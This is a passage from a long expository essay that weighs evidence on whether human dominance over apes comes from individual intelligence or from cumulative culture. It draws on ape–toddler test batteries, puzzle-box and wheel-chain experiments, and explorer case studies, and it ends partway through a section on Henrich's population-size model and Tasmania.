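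Specialists also disagree about whether the human brain is laid out differently from those of other primates. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) reports that the prefrontal region, which is important for planning, holds about 8 percent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who directed that work, calls the human brain "remarkable, but it is not exceptional" in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*. *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network* measured volume instead and found that several frontal regions take up a larger share of the brain in humans than in chimpanzees.

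Nobody knows how to convert brain size or neuron counts into intelligence. Even among primates, the evidence that neuron counts determine mental ability "remains ambiguous", according to *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*. A human brain is larger than a chimpanzee's and mostly similar in kind, but only tests of behaviour can show what the extra tissue does.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

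The best-known comparison is *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), in which Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans from an Indonesian care centre and 105 German children aged two and a half. None had seen the tests before. The children had been talking for about a year and were several years from starting school.

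The researchers set out to test two explanations of human ability. One is that a bigger brain improves all thinking, from memory to planning. If so, children should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. The other, the *cultural intelligence hypothesis*, is that humans differ from other apes mainly in early-developing social skills for learning from others. In that case, young children should be about as good as apes at dealing with objects but much better at dealing with people. Adults' other abilities would come later, as children use their social skills to absorb their society's knowledge.

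Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Ten tested understanding of the physical world and included following a hidden reward as it moved, choosing the larger of two amounts, and working out from a rattle which cup was full. The other six were social and covered copying a solution, communicating by gesture, and *theory of mind*, the understanding of what others see, want and know. The scores are percentages of correct responses.

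| Type of task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning by watching | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but children scored about twice as high as either ape species on the social ones. The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain if humans are just better at everything.

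Two short tasks have a large effect on these averages. Learning by watching was tested in only three trials, but it counts for a third of the social score and produces about two-thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees. Without it, the gap shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. The tie on physical tasks depends on a single trial, pulling in a reward with a stick, in which chimpanzees succeeded 74 percent of the time and children 23 percent. Without that trial, the children lead on physical tasks by about 73 to 67. Their lead is still much larger on social tasks, which is consistent with the hypothesis, but it is too simple to say that children are equal to chimpanzees with objects and better with people.

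Herrmann and colleagues noted that children did better than apes on all three tasks that required a judgement about causes before acting. They accept that the special human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, of which other people's thoughts may be just one kind.

The tests may also be too coarse to measure intelligence well. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well overall as the apes on the same tests, though such monkeys have only 1 to 3 billion cortical neurons. In *The lemur baseline*, lemurs even beat the apes on theory of mind, though it is hard to believe that they understand other minds better than chimpanzees do. Participants could also guess the answer on about 90 percent of the physical tasks, which makes real differences harder to detect.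 So a tie between a toddler and a chimpanzee on these tasks is rather weak evidence that they are equally able.

### The puzzle box

A test that lets participants build on earlier solutions might reveal more. Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a box with three stages (*Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, 2012). Pushing a door aside released a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best one. The animals got carrot, then apple, then grapes, and the children got increasingly attractive stickers.

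Of 35 children aged three and four, 15 reached the third stage within two and a half hours. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it in 30 hours, and four more reached the second. Two capuchins reached the second stage in 53 hours, and none reached the third. The researchers also trained one female in each of four other chimpanzee groups to solve the whole box in front of the rest, but the demonstrations made little difference.

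The children worked on the box together. They gave each other instructions 23 times ("push that button there"), copied what they had just seen, and gave away 215 of the stickers they had won. No chimpanzee or capuchin taught another or voluntarily handed over food. Children who received more instruction and more gifts got further, and all 15 who reached the last stage had benefited from teaching, copying or gifts. Of the eight who never solved the first stage, seven had received none of these.

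Dean and colleagues conclude that a package of teaching, imitation and generosity makes cumulative culture possible. But they did not test whether children could solve the box alone. A follow-up, *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, tested this and found that some children reached the last stage without help. If one child can do in a short session what groups of chimpanzees rarely manage in 30 hours, at least some of the difference lies in individual problem-solving. Familiarity may also explain some of it, since nursery children have plenty of toys with buttons and dials.

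Chimpanzees may also do badly because they stick to what already works. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees learned a laborious way to get a reward from a box and then watched another chimpanzee use a quicker one, but only a few switched. When the researchers made the old method much slower, most of those who had a skilled chimpanzee to watch switched, so they could learn the new method but hadn't bothered to before.

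Children seem more flexible than chimpanzees, but the contrast is less sharp than it first looks. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) gave a similar choice to 167 children aged three to five. Most switched to the better method, but 85 percent of those who switched later went back to the old one at least once.

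In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, chimpanzee researcher Victoria Horner says that chimpanzees can imitate and behave generously, and that there is suggestive evidence of teaching when they crack nuts. She thinks humans are much better at cumulative culture, but she doesn't think the puzzle box proves that chimpanzees have none. That seems fair, because failure at one box in a few dozen hours is weak evidence of what a species can do over generations.

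### The chimpanzee that beat students

Apes sometimes appear to do better than humans on a mental task. In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported on Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University who had learned the order of the numerals 1 to 9. Five numerals flashed on a touch screen, white squares replaced them, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they covered. With only a fifth of a second to look, he was right about 80 percent of the time, while university students managed about 40 percent. Russell used this sort of result against Kelly when he wrote that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people.

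But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In 2009, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extensive practice at the same task, and they became about as accurate as Ayumu. Ayumu's mother, Ai, had done no better than the students. These results show that a chimpanzee can match a trained human at a demanding memory task, but not that chimpanzees have better memories than humans. Apes did beat the toddlers at using a stick to rake in rewards and at tracking objects that changed places, although nobody would expect them to beat human adults at either.

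### Home-raised children, captive apes

Unequal preparation gave the chimpanzee an advantage in the memory test. In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) argue that it has favored humans in nearly every other comparison. They liken this research to early intelligence testing in the United States, when psychologists attributed recent immigrants' low scores to ancestry instead of unfamiliarity with English. The children in the ape studies grew up in homes where people routinely pointed at things and handed them over, while most of the apes grew up in institutions. The two groups also differed in age, recruitment, test setting and test procedure. Leavens and colleagues list nine well-known studies with such problems, including the one by Herrmann and colleagues, whose chimpanzees and orangutans were between 3 and 21 years old.

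Some of these complaints fit the 2007 study less well than others. Leavens and colleagues object that apes were tested in cages and children were not, but the children in that study also sat behind a window and pointed through holes in it. Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated some other objections. Their apes had grown up in close contact with human carers and approached new people and objects more boldly than the children did, so shyness is unlikely to explain the apes' low scores on the social tasks. Captivity had probably not dulled the chimpanzees' minds in general either, since they did not do badly on the physical tasks.

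The main objection, that the children had more practice at the social tasks, still stands. Home life constantly trains a child to read gestures and copy adults, but not especially to track hidden rewards, so unequal upbringing could produce the observed pattern. Leavens and colleagues point to an earlier experiment with two apes raised among people, Chantek and Erika, who used pointing to find hidden objects about as well as the children did. In 2011, Jamie Russell and colleagues used many of the 2007 tasks to compare ordinary captive apes with apes raised in a rich human social environment. The human-raised apes did better, especially at communication, and scored much like two-and-a-half-year-old children. Very few apes have had such an upbringing, so these results are suggestive at best. Still, they make it likely that part of the social gap in the 2007 results comes from experience.

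Human upbringing has never taken an ape much beyond the level of a toddler. In the early 1930s, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a chimpanzee called Gua alongside their infant son for nine months. Gua kept up with the boy on many practical tests but never learned to speak. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up around people and used a keyboard of symbols, could follow spoken requests about as well as a two-year-old girl. Children soon progress from there to stories and arithmetic, but no ape has made the same progress.

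### What toddlers leave out

Because human brains mature slowly, testing children at two and a half may miss abilities that are largely inborn but appear later. In 2014, Victoria Wobber and colleagues compared children with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages, from two to four. At two, children and apes did about equally well on physical tasks, but children were already ahead on social ones. By four, children were ahead on both, while the apes' physical scores had hardly changed.

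Both explanations predict this improvement. Children might reason better about objects because they have spent two more years learning from other people, or because their larger brains have had two more years to develop. The tie at age two and a half may therefore be temporary, and not a sign that humans and apes have the same basic ability to reason about the physical world.

Some researchers think the minds of adult humans and apes differ in kind rather than degree. In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argue that other animals can learn about relations they perceive, such as one object being larger than another, but only humans reason about relations between relations, for example by seeing that a key is to a lock as a password is to an account. They also think only humans explain events by causes nobody can see, such as gravity or a false belief.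 In 2012, the philosopher Krist Vaesen reviewed nine mental abilities involved in tool use, including causal reasoning, self-control and teaching, and found striking differences between humans and great apes in eight of them.

This is probably the best case for a large individual gap, since reasoning about unseen causes would help with almost any technology. It also fits the toddlers' lead on the causal tasks. But claims that apes lack some ability have often proved wrong. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) reviews 25 years of experiments and concludes that apes understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others, and that they notice when they are unsure and look for more information. In 2016, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues found that apes even look towards the place where a person with a false belief is about to search, although scholars dispute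 whether that requires understanding the belief. And the human adults in such comparisons have language and schooling, which give them a lot of practice with analogies and unseen causes.

### Why no one can put a number on the gap

A two-and-a-half-year-old child seems slightly better than a chimpanzee at most reasoning about objects and much better at learning from people, though differences in upbringing exaggerate the second gap. By adulthood, the gap is enormous on almost any test that requires language or abstract reasoning. No study supports a figure such as "three times as intelligent", because the ratio depends on which tasks the researchers choose.

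Researchers can study apes raised by apes, apes raised by people, and people raised by people. To separate nature from upbringing, they would also need people raised without any human culture, and no such group exists. Children who survived extreme neglect cannot stand in for it because they suffered too much other harm. Apes raised by people show that upbringing alone cannot explain the gap between adult apes and adult humans, so some of it must be inborn. But nobody can measure how much difference an inborn human advantage would make by itself.

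A human's inborn mental advantage over an ape might be worth surprisingly little without culture. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills. If so, inborn ability and upbringing multiply each other's effects, and asking what share each contributes is like asking how much of a field's area comes from its length. This matters for the second species argument because a normal human adult's intelligence already includes a good deal of what other people have worked out. Comparing one adult with one gorilla therefore cannot show that individual intelligence, in the strict sense, made humans dominant.

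## Does culture explain human success better than individual intelligence does?

Culture may explain human dominance better than the difference in intelligence between one human and one ape does. The best-known defenders of the cultural explanation are Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who study how culture evolves. In *The cultural niche* (2011), they accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, but deny that this is enough to explain how people came to live almost everywhere on land.

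Boyd and colleagues' main example is the Inuit of the central Arctic, where winter temperatures average between −25 and −35 °C. To survive there, people had to know that caribou skins taken in autumn make the best winter clothes, and how to sew waterproof boots with thread made from sinew. They also had to build snow houses that stayed at 10 to 20 °C inside, burn seal fat in stone lamps because there was no wood for fires, and harpoon seals at their breathing holes. Boyd and colleagues think the reader could not work all this out alone.

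### How knowledge builds up

Cumulative culture depends first on *transmission fidelity*, or how accurately one learner copies a skill or idea from another. Suppose a method has 20 steps. If learners copy each step correctly 95 percent of the time, only 36 percent get the whole method right. If they copy each step correctly 99 percent of the time, 82 percent do. Even at that higher accuracy, the method has only a 13 percent chance of passing through ten learners in a row without a mistake.

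When an adult opens a puzzle box and includes some pointless actions, children usually copy those too, while chimpanzees mostly skip them and get the reward more efficiently. Copying this faithfully preserves steps whose purpose the learner can't see, even though it can look foolish.

Because copying is never perfect, it also matters whom people copy. In an example from Boyd and colleagues, a boy notices that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own. The uncle's bow is thicker, tapers less and has a different plait in the sinew. The boy copies all three features, although only the plait made the difference. If he then copies the bow's shape from another good hunter, he may end up with a better bow than anyone had before, without inventing anything. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* points out that if people copied only what most others did, new designs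 would never spread, however useful.

Most improvements are small, for a reason the biologist Ronald Fisher worked out for genes. If a design, such as a bow, is already fairly good, about half of small random changes will help, but a large random change will usually make it worse. Someone who works alone has only one lifetime to make small changes, and no one inherits them. People who learn from others can start from the best bow their grandparents' generation had.

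Greenland kayaks show how untidy the process can be. Hunters could not fire guns from their kayaks because the boats veered off course as soon as they put down the paddle. In 1824, a well-known hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, then fastened a wooden plate to the stern like a European ship's rudder. Neither worked well. Younger hunters copied the plate anyway, but they made it badly and, out of embarrassment, hid it below the waterline, where it kept the kayak straight. Over the next 50 years, others refined it into a proper keel. Boyd and colleagues use the story to show that luck and imitation can replace insight. But Reimer understood the problem and deliberately looked for a solution, so individual reasoning also played a part.

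### Why copying is not enough

In the simplest models, copying saves individuals effort but leaves the population no better off. Suppose an up-to-date technique brings a benefit of 10 and working it out takes effort equivalent to 2, so that people who learn for themselves gain 8. The first copiers gain nearly 10, because almost everyone around them has an up-to-date technique. As copiers multiply, more of them copy other copiers, and because the environment keeps changing, more of what they copy is out of date. Copying stops spreading once copiers gain only 8 on average, which is what everyone would gain if nobody copied. The anthropologist Alan Rogers published a version of this result in 1988.

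Copying therefore helps a population only if it also helps the population produce better techniques. Boyd and colleagues think it can do so in several ways. People can work things out for themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard. They can improve on what they have copied. They can also compare several teachers and follow the most successful. Following the most successful teacher takes very little intelligence, but the other two methods take some individual judgement, so individual intelligence still plays a part in this model.

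Once a group has plenty of knowledge worth learning, natural selection favours genes that make people better at learning it. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, argue that this is why human brains grew. They say the 56 billion neurons our lineage gained over about two million years were for learning from others and teaching them, rather than for solving problems individually. Larger brains could hold more culture, which favoured still larger brains and longer childhoods for learning. Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2016) extends the argument to the rest of the body. Cooked food, for example, let people manage with smaller teeth and shorter guts.

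The archaeological record fits only part of this account. In 2024, Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps needed to make stone tools from the past 3.3 million years. They found that tools did not become clearly too complex for one person to invent until about 600,000 years ago, when hominin brains were already more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's. Earlier hominins may have made complex tools from wood or hide, but these would have rotted away. Culture is therefore a good explanation for the last stage of brain growth, but a more speculative one for the earlier stages.

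The same feedback helps explain why other species did not follow. A brain that is good at learning from others takes a lot of energy to grow, and it is of little use to an animal whose companions know nothing worth learning. Henrich calls this the start-up problem. He suggests that our ancestors got past it because they lived on the ground in large groups, for protection against predators, which gave them more companions to learn from. Fathers and other relatives also helped raise the children, which made it easier to have large-brained offspring. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, give more credit to the hunter-gatherer way of life, in which people moved between camps and cooperated with non-relatives. Both accounts are plausible, but they are hard to test because what they explain happened only once.

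### The cognitive niche

The main rival to the cultural explanation is that individual reasoning played a much larger part in human success. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker starts from the fact that almost everything an animal eats is part of another living thing, which evolves defences against being eaten. Prey evolve speed or armour, and plants evolve poisons. Other animals evolve ways around these defences over many generations. Humans can find ways around them within a lifetime by reasoning about cause and effect, for example by inventing a trap or working out how to remove a poison. Their prey can respond only by evolving, which is much too slow. The moa could not evolve defences in time when people reached New Zealand.

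Pinker argues that reasoning about causes evolved together with grammatical language and cooperation outside the family, and that each ability makes the others more valuable. Someone who teaches a neighbour to fish still knows how to fish, so people can give knowledge away without losing it and can earn a favour in return. Language makes such gifts possible, but it is useful only among people who cooperate enough to talk to each other.

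Pinker illustrates this with an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else. At the entrance they lit material from old termite nests, which burns slowly and gives off thick smoke. They sealed the other exits where smoke came out. After they had dug several holes without success, one man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot through the ground. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo at once. Pinker says the hunters had inherited some of this knowledge and improvised the rest.

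Pinker's other evidence does little to distinguish the two views. Among hunter-gatherers, males eat more than they produce until they are 18, and their hunting returns peak at about 32. This shows that hunting takes a long time to learn, which both sides would expect. Pinker also predicts that geneticists will find signs of natural selection in genes that affect intelligence, language and social life. The cultural explanation makes much the same prediction, since learning from others requires all three.

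The two sides do disagree about why other clever animals have not spread across the world. Boyd and colleagues point out that chimpanzees can solve problems that baffle monkeys, and monkeys are far ahead of opossums, yet none of these animals lives in nearly as many habitats as people do. They argue that flexible thinking varies gradually among animals, but humans differ sharply from all other animals in cultural learning, so cultural learning better explains why only humans have spread so widely. Pinker could reply that reasoning also has a threshold, and that only humans have crossed it.

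A better way to compare the two views is to ask how well people understand the techniques they depend on. If reasoning produced those techniques, at least some people should know why they work, whereas culture could have built them up through copying and selection without anyone understanding them.

### Stranded explorers

The most famous evidence for the cultural explanation comes from European explorers who ran out of food in places where other people lived well. In 1845, Sir John Franklin sailed for the Arctic with two ships, a large library and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd points out in *Culture*, an essay for the Leakey Foundation, that Inuit have lived on the region's animals for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He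 learned from the local Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dog sleds, and his crew survived.

In 1861, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian outback, on their way back from the north coast. The local Yandruwandha people, who knew how to live there, gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern with spore cases that can be ground into flour. The Yandruwandha moved away after Burke fired a gun during a quarrel over a suspected theft, and the three men began to prepare nardoo themselves. They ate large amounts of it but still wasted away. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers had probably left out the steps that make it safe. Burke and Wills died within weeks. King found the Yandruwandha again, and they fed him until a rescue party arrived.

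These cases are less decisive than they look. Hungry, sick men are poorly placed to invent anything, and two years is a short time to match the work of many generations. More than a hundred of Franklin's men were still alive when they abandoned the ships in 1848, and the Netsilik lived in much smaller groups, so even expert hunters might have failed to feed so many. Amundsen, by contrast, had only six men with him. Writers also tend to choose disasters as their examples. In 1743, four Russian hunters were stranded on an island in Svalbard with very few supplies, and three of them were still alive when a ship came six years later. They made spears from driftwood and nails, and a bow strung with bear sinew. But they had grown up around Arctic hunting, so their own culture had helped prepare them.

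A more serious problem is that the explorers were just as intelligent as the local people, so the comparison can show only how much local knowledge matters. It can't show how the explorers would have fared with less intelligence, or whether the Inuit could have developed their tools without being good at reasoning. The cases do show that a clever person can't work out how to live just anywhere, but Pinker doesn't claim otherwise, since he gives language and inherited know-how a large role.

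The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are better evidence, because they were experienced hunters living at home. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people, and custom required families to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors badly needed the kayak, the bow and the three-pronged fishing spear, and remembered that these tools had existed, but could not recreate them for about 40 years. Visitors from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools around 1862, and the Polar Inuit took them up at once. This is hard to explain if people can usually work out how to make such tools by reasoning, especially if they roughly remember the finished product.

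### Cassava and bows

Some techniques work even though the people who use them cannot explain why. Bitter cassava, a starchy root from South America, contains compounds that release cyanide. Henrich's 2016 book describes how the Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon prepare it. They scrape and grate the roots, wash them to separate the fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents sudden poisoning, but enough cyanide can remain to cause serious illness after years. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* notes that such amounts are too small to taste. A woman who skipped the later steps would notice nothing wrong, and if she fell ill years later, she would have no obvious reason to blame the cassava.

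Portuguese traders took cassava to Africa several centuries ago without the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in some African regions. This supports Henrich's view that the full method is hard to reinvent, but it also shows a weakness of copying without understanding. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who do not know why a technique works will struggle to adapt it when their materials or surroundings change. Reasoning may also have helped people in the Amazon develop the early steps of the method, since bitterness and sudden sickness are easy to connect with food.

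Some hidden benefits attributed to cultural practices may not exist. Boyd and colleagues suggest that people in the Americas learned to enjoy chilli peppers because chilli protected them from germs in meat, although none of them knew this. But in 2021, Lindell Bromham and colleagues compared recipes from around the world and found little evidence that spicy food is an adaptation to infection. If chilli does not protect people, eating it is not an example of a cultural practice with a benefit that nobody understood.

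A team that included Boyd tested understanding more directly among the Hadza of Tanzania, whose men get most of their meat by hunting with bows. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) reports that Jacob Harris and Brian Wood asked 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77 and from five camps, how small changes to a bow would affect its noise or the speed of the arrow. One question was whether an arrow would fly faster if the string sat farther from the inside of the bow. The researchers compared the answers with engineering tests.

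The bow makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others. Older men did no better than younger ones, and no group of experts knew much more than the rest. Some features of the bows seemed to follow custom rather than an attempt to improve performance. These men start making toy bows at about three years old and depend on the real ones for food, so they have had ample chance to learn the mechanics. Their results show that people can make and pass on an excellent weapon with only partial understanding, but not that they could do so with none. A skilled maker may also know things by feel that he cannot put into words. Harris does not treat the two explanations as mutually exclusive, and says that some parts of the design were more likely than others to involve causal knowledge.

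### The wheel experiment

Interviews can show what people understand now, but not whether the improvements required understanding. In 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues, including Boyd, tried to test this in a laboratory in Lille. They used a four-spoked wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. Each spoke had a weight that could slide towards the hub or the rim. Weights near the hub make the wheel easier to spin, and an uneven arrangement can give it a better start.

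The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and everyone after the first saw the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. The average speed on the final attempt rose from 124 metres an hour for the first person to 146 for the fifth; the maximum was about 154. This cut the descent time from roughly 29 seconds to 25.

The wheels improved a good deal along the chains, but the students' understanding of them did not. After their attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first people in the chains got an average of 4.6 right and the fifth got 4.5, while guessing would give about 3.3.

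In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, which made no clear difference to how fast the wheels improved. Most of the theories covered only one of the two principles or neither. Students who received a theory about one principle understood that principle better but the other one worse, apparently because they stopped trying wheels that might have taught them about it. Teaching people an incomplete explanation can therefore narrow their search.

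François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon suspected that the understanding test was flawed. As they explain in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, it offered three answers for each pair: the first wheel, the second, or no difference. "No difference" was always wrong, but students who expected each answer to be right about equally often might have chosen it a third of the time, which would have lowered their scores and hidden some of what they had learned. The team rebuilt the wheel and wrote two new tests of 24 questions each, without that option. This time, understanding rose along the chains as the wheels got faster.

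The Lyon result undermines the claim that understanding did not improve, but it does not show that understanding made the wheels faster. Later students saw better wheels and may have learned from them why they were better. A third version of the experiment, *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024), tested 90 people in Gothenburg. People's scores on the multiple-choice test were unrelated to the speed of their wheels. But their written theories became more accurate over the first four generations, and those who wrote better theories also built faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the multiple-choice test missed much of what people knew, because it tested them on comparing wheels when they had learned to build them.

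The three versions provide little evidence about how people invented the bow. In Gothenburg, each weight had 12 possible positions, which allowed 20,736 arrangements, and the researchers had already designed the wheel and chosen the goal. The participants also came from universities and had presumably all learned some physics at school. Still, the experiments make it likely that a design can improve faster than anyone's understanding of it. Derex's team noted that their students placed the weights far more sensibly than they would have by chance, and never claimed that reasoning was useless.

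Reasoning may matter most for accurate copying, which is usually seen as a social skill. Osiurak and Reynaud, in *The elephant in the room*, argue that researchers have focused on imitation and teaching and overlooked the ability to think about physical objects. In a later experiment, reported in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, chains of participants worked on a device with only partial or degraded information about earlier solutions. The device and people's understanding of it still improved along the chains, and their solutions became more alike. Blind copying would have passed on the gaps and errors. People who have some idea of how a device works can fill in what is missing, which may be how a method with 20 steps can pass through more than a few learners without being lost.

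### Cumulative culture in other animals

Boyd and colleagues wrote in 2011 that there were no convincing cases of other animals building up complex behaviour that individuals could not learn alone. Two experiments published in 2024 weakened that claim. Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box that took two steps to open, with sugar water only after the second. No bee solved it alone, and the researchers had to add a temporary reward for the first step to train demonstrators. But a third of the untrained bees paired with a demonstrator learned both steps without that reward.

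Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. The chimpanzees had to pull out a drawer, hold it open, put a ball in it and push it shut to get peanuts. None managed it in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill. This result also makes chimpanzees' earlier failures at the three-stage puzzle box weaker evidence of a fixed limit.

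Both experiments show that animals can learn from others what they fail to invent, which many researchers had thought only humans could do. Neither shows knowledge building up, because in both cases people designed the solution and taught the first animal. Homing pigeons come closer to accumulating knowledge. In 2017, Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro flew pigeons home in pairs and repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a new one. The routes became more direct over several such generations. But a route cannot be shorter than a straight line, so there was soon little left to improve.

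Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024) that this kind of limit separates animals from people. They accept that other animals have cumulative culture and sometimes copy very accurately, so neither can explain human success. Human culture differs because there seems to be no limit to what it can contain. They suggest this is because people can imagine and carry out long sequences of actions with goals nested inside other goals. Someone who makes a bow to hunt a deer may first have to make a knife to cut the wood, and glue to hold the knife together.

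This seems a better description of the difference than simply dividing species into those with cumulative culture and those without it. It also partly abandons the purely cultural explanation. If human culture is open-ended because of how individual people think and plan, then a fact about individual minds explains why it went so much further than chimpanzee culture. Morgan and Feldman offer this as a hypothesis, which nobody has yet tested thoroughly.

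### How culture and intelligence multiply each other

The two explanations are more compatible than the debate between them suggests. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* defends the cultural explanation but gives individual creativity and judgement a key role. It argues that fairly weak intelligence, applied by a whole population over generations, can produce better designs than any single genius could. Culture also improves individual thinking. Henrich and Muthukrishna point out that some societies counted only "one, two, three, many", while schoolchildren who have learned fractions and written numerals can solve problems that the cleverest adults of earlier times could not have solved. Scores on tests of abstract reasoning have risen greatly in rich countries over the past century, much too fast for genetic change to be the cause.

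The threshold calculation shows why it is difficult to divide the credit between inventiveness and cultural transmission, since their effects multiply. If each generation discovers D techniques and passes on a share f of its knowledge, knowledge levels off at D/(1 − f). A species that discovers one technique per generation and passes on half of its knowledge levels off at two techniques. Tripling its inventiveness would raise that to six, and passing on 99 percent of its knowledge instead would raise it to 100. Both changes together would raise it to 300, a gain of 298 techniques, while the separate gains of 4 and 98 add up to 102.

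With these made-up numbers, better copying matters far more than better invention, which roughly matches the cultural explanation. But copying is not purely social. If people use their understanding of objects to fill gaps in what they have learned, as the Lyon experiments suggest, then better reasoning raises f as well as D. A modest improvement in individual minds could then matter a great deal in a species that already copies well.

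The better explanation depends on the comparison. Culture explains much better than individual intelligence why people today can do so much more than people 20,000 years ago, whose brains were at least as large as ours. But it cannot fully explain why humans built up so much more culture than chimpanzees did, because apes raised by people show that part of the difference is inborn. That part probably includes both a greater readiness to learn from others and a better grasp of causes, but the evidence so far does not show which came first.

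## How much do population size and contact between groups matter?

How much a society knows may depend on how many people its members can learn from. A large population is more likely to include an unusually good bow maker, and if others can watch that person work, everyone's bows may improve. Muthukrishna and Henrich call a population linked in this way a *collective brain*, whose members together invent, store and recombine ideas through social learning. If human power comes mainly from having many well-connected people, less of it comes from the difference between an individual human and an individual ape.

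### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned this idea into an equation. Suppose N people practise a skill, such as making nets, and each has a score for how well they do it. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most end up worse than that person because the skill is hard to learn, but a few end up better through luck or a successful experiment.

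Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of high scores. Two numbers describe it. The copying loss, α, is how far the most common result falls short of the expert's score, and β measures how widely the learners' results spread. The change in average skill from one generation to the next then has two parts:

- **Gain from choosing the best teacher.** The best of N people scores, on average, β ln N above the population's average, where ln is the natural logarithm.
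- **Loss from imperfect copying.** The average learner falls short of the expert by α − βε, where ε is a mathematical constant of about 0.577. This is slightly less than α because the few very high scores pull up the average.

Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in average skill:

Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Skill improves if the result is positive, which requires a population larger than

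N* = exp(α/β − ε)

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to maintain. The critical population is about 615 people at a ratio of 7, about 1,670 at 8, and about 4,550 at 9. If β is 1 and α is 7, a population of 1,000 gains about half a point of skill per generation, while a population of 100 loses about 1.8 points.

Extra people help less and less in this model, because skill depends on the logarithm of N. Going from one million people to two million adds only as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. But the critical population rises steeply with difficulty, by a factor of about 2.7 for each increase of one in the ratio, so a small population can keep simple skills while losing hard ones. Variety among learners also helps, because if they all make the same mistakes, β is small and hardly anyone surpasses the expert.

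In the model, at least, individual intelligence and population size can substitute for each other. If cleverer learners brought the ratio for some skill down from 9 to 7, 615 of them could maintain what would otherwise take 4,550 people.

The size of the effect depends on the shape of the curve. The philosopher Krist Vaesen replaced the Gumbel distribution with a bell curve in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012). Small populations still lost skills in his model, but somewhat less easily, because exceptional experts are rarer under a bell curve.

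### Did Tasmania lose its tools?

Henrich designed the model to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had so few kinds of tool. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. People 200 kilometres away on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and fishing nets.

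Tasmanians had once used more bone tools. At Rocky Cape, in the north-west, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago, and fish bones disappear around the same time. Early European visitors reported that Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish.

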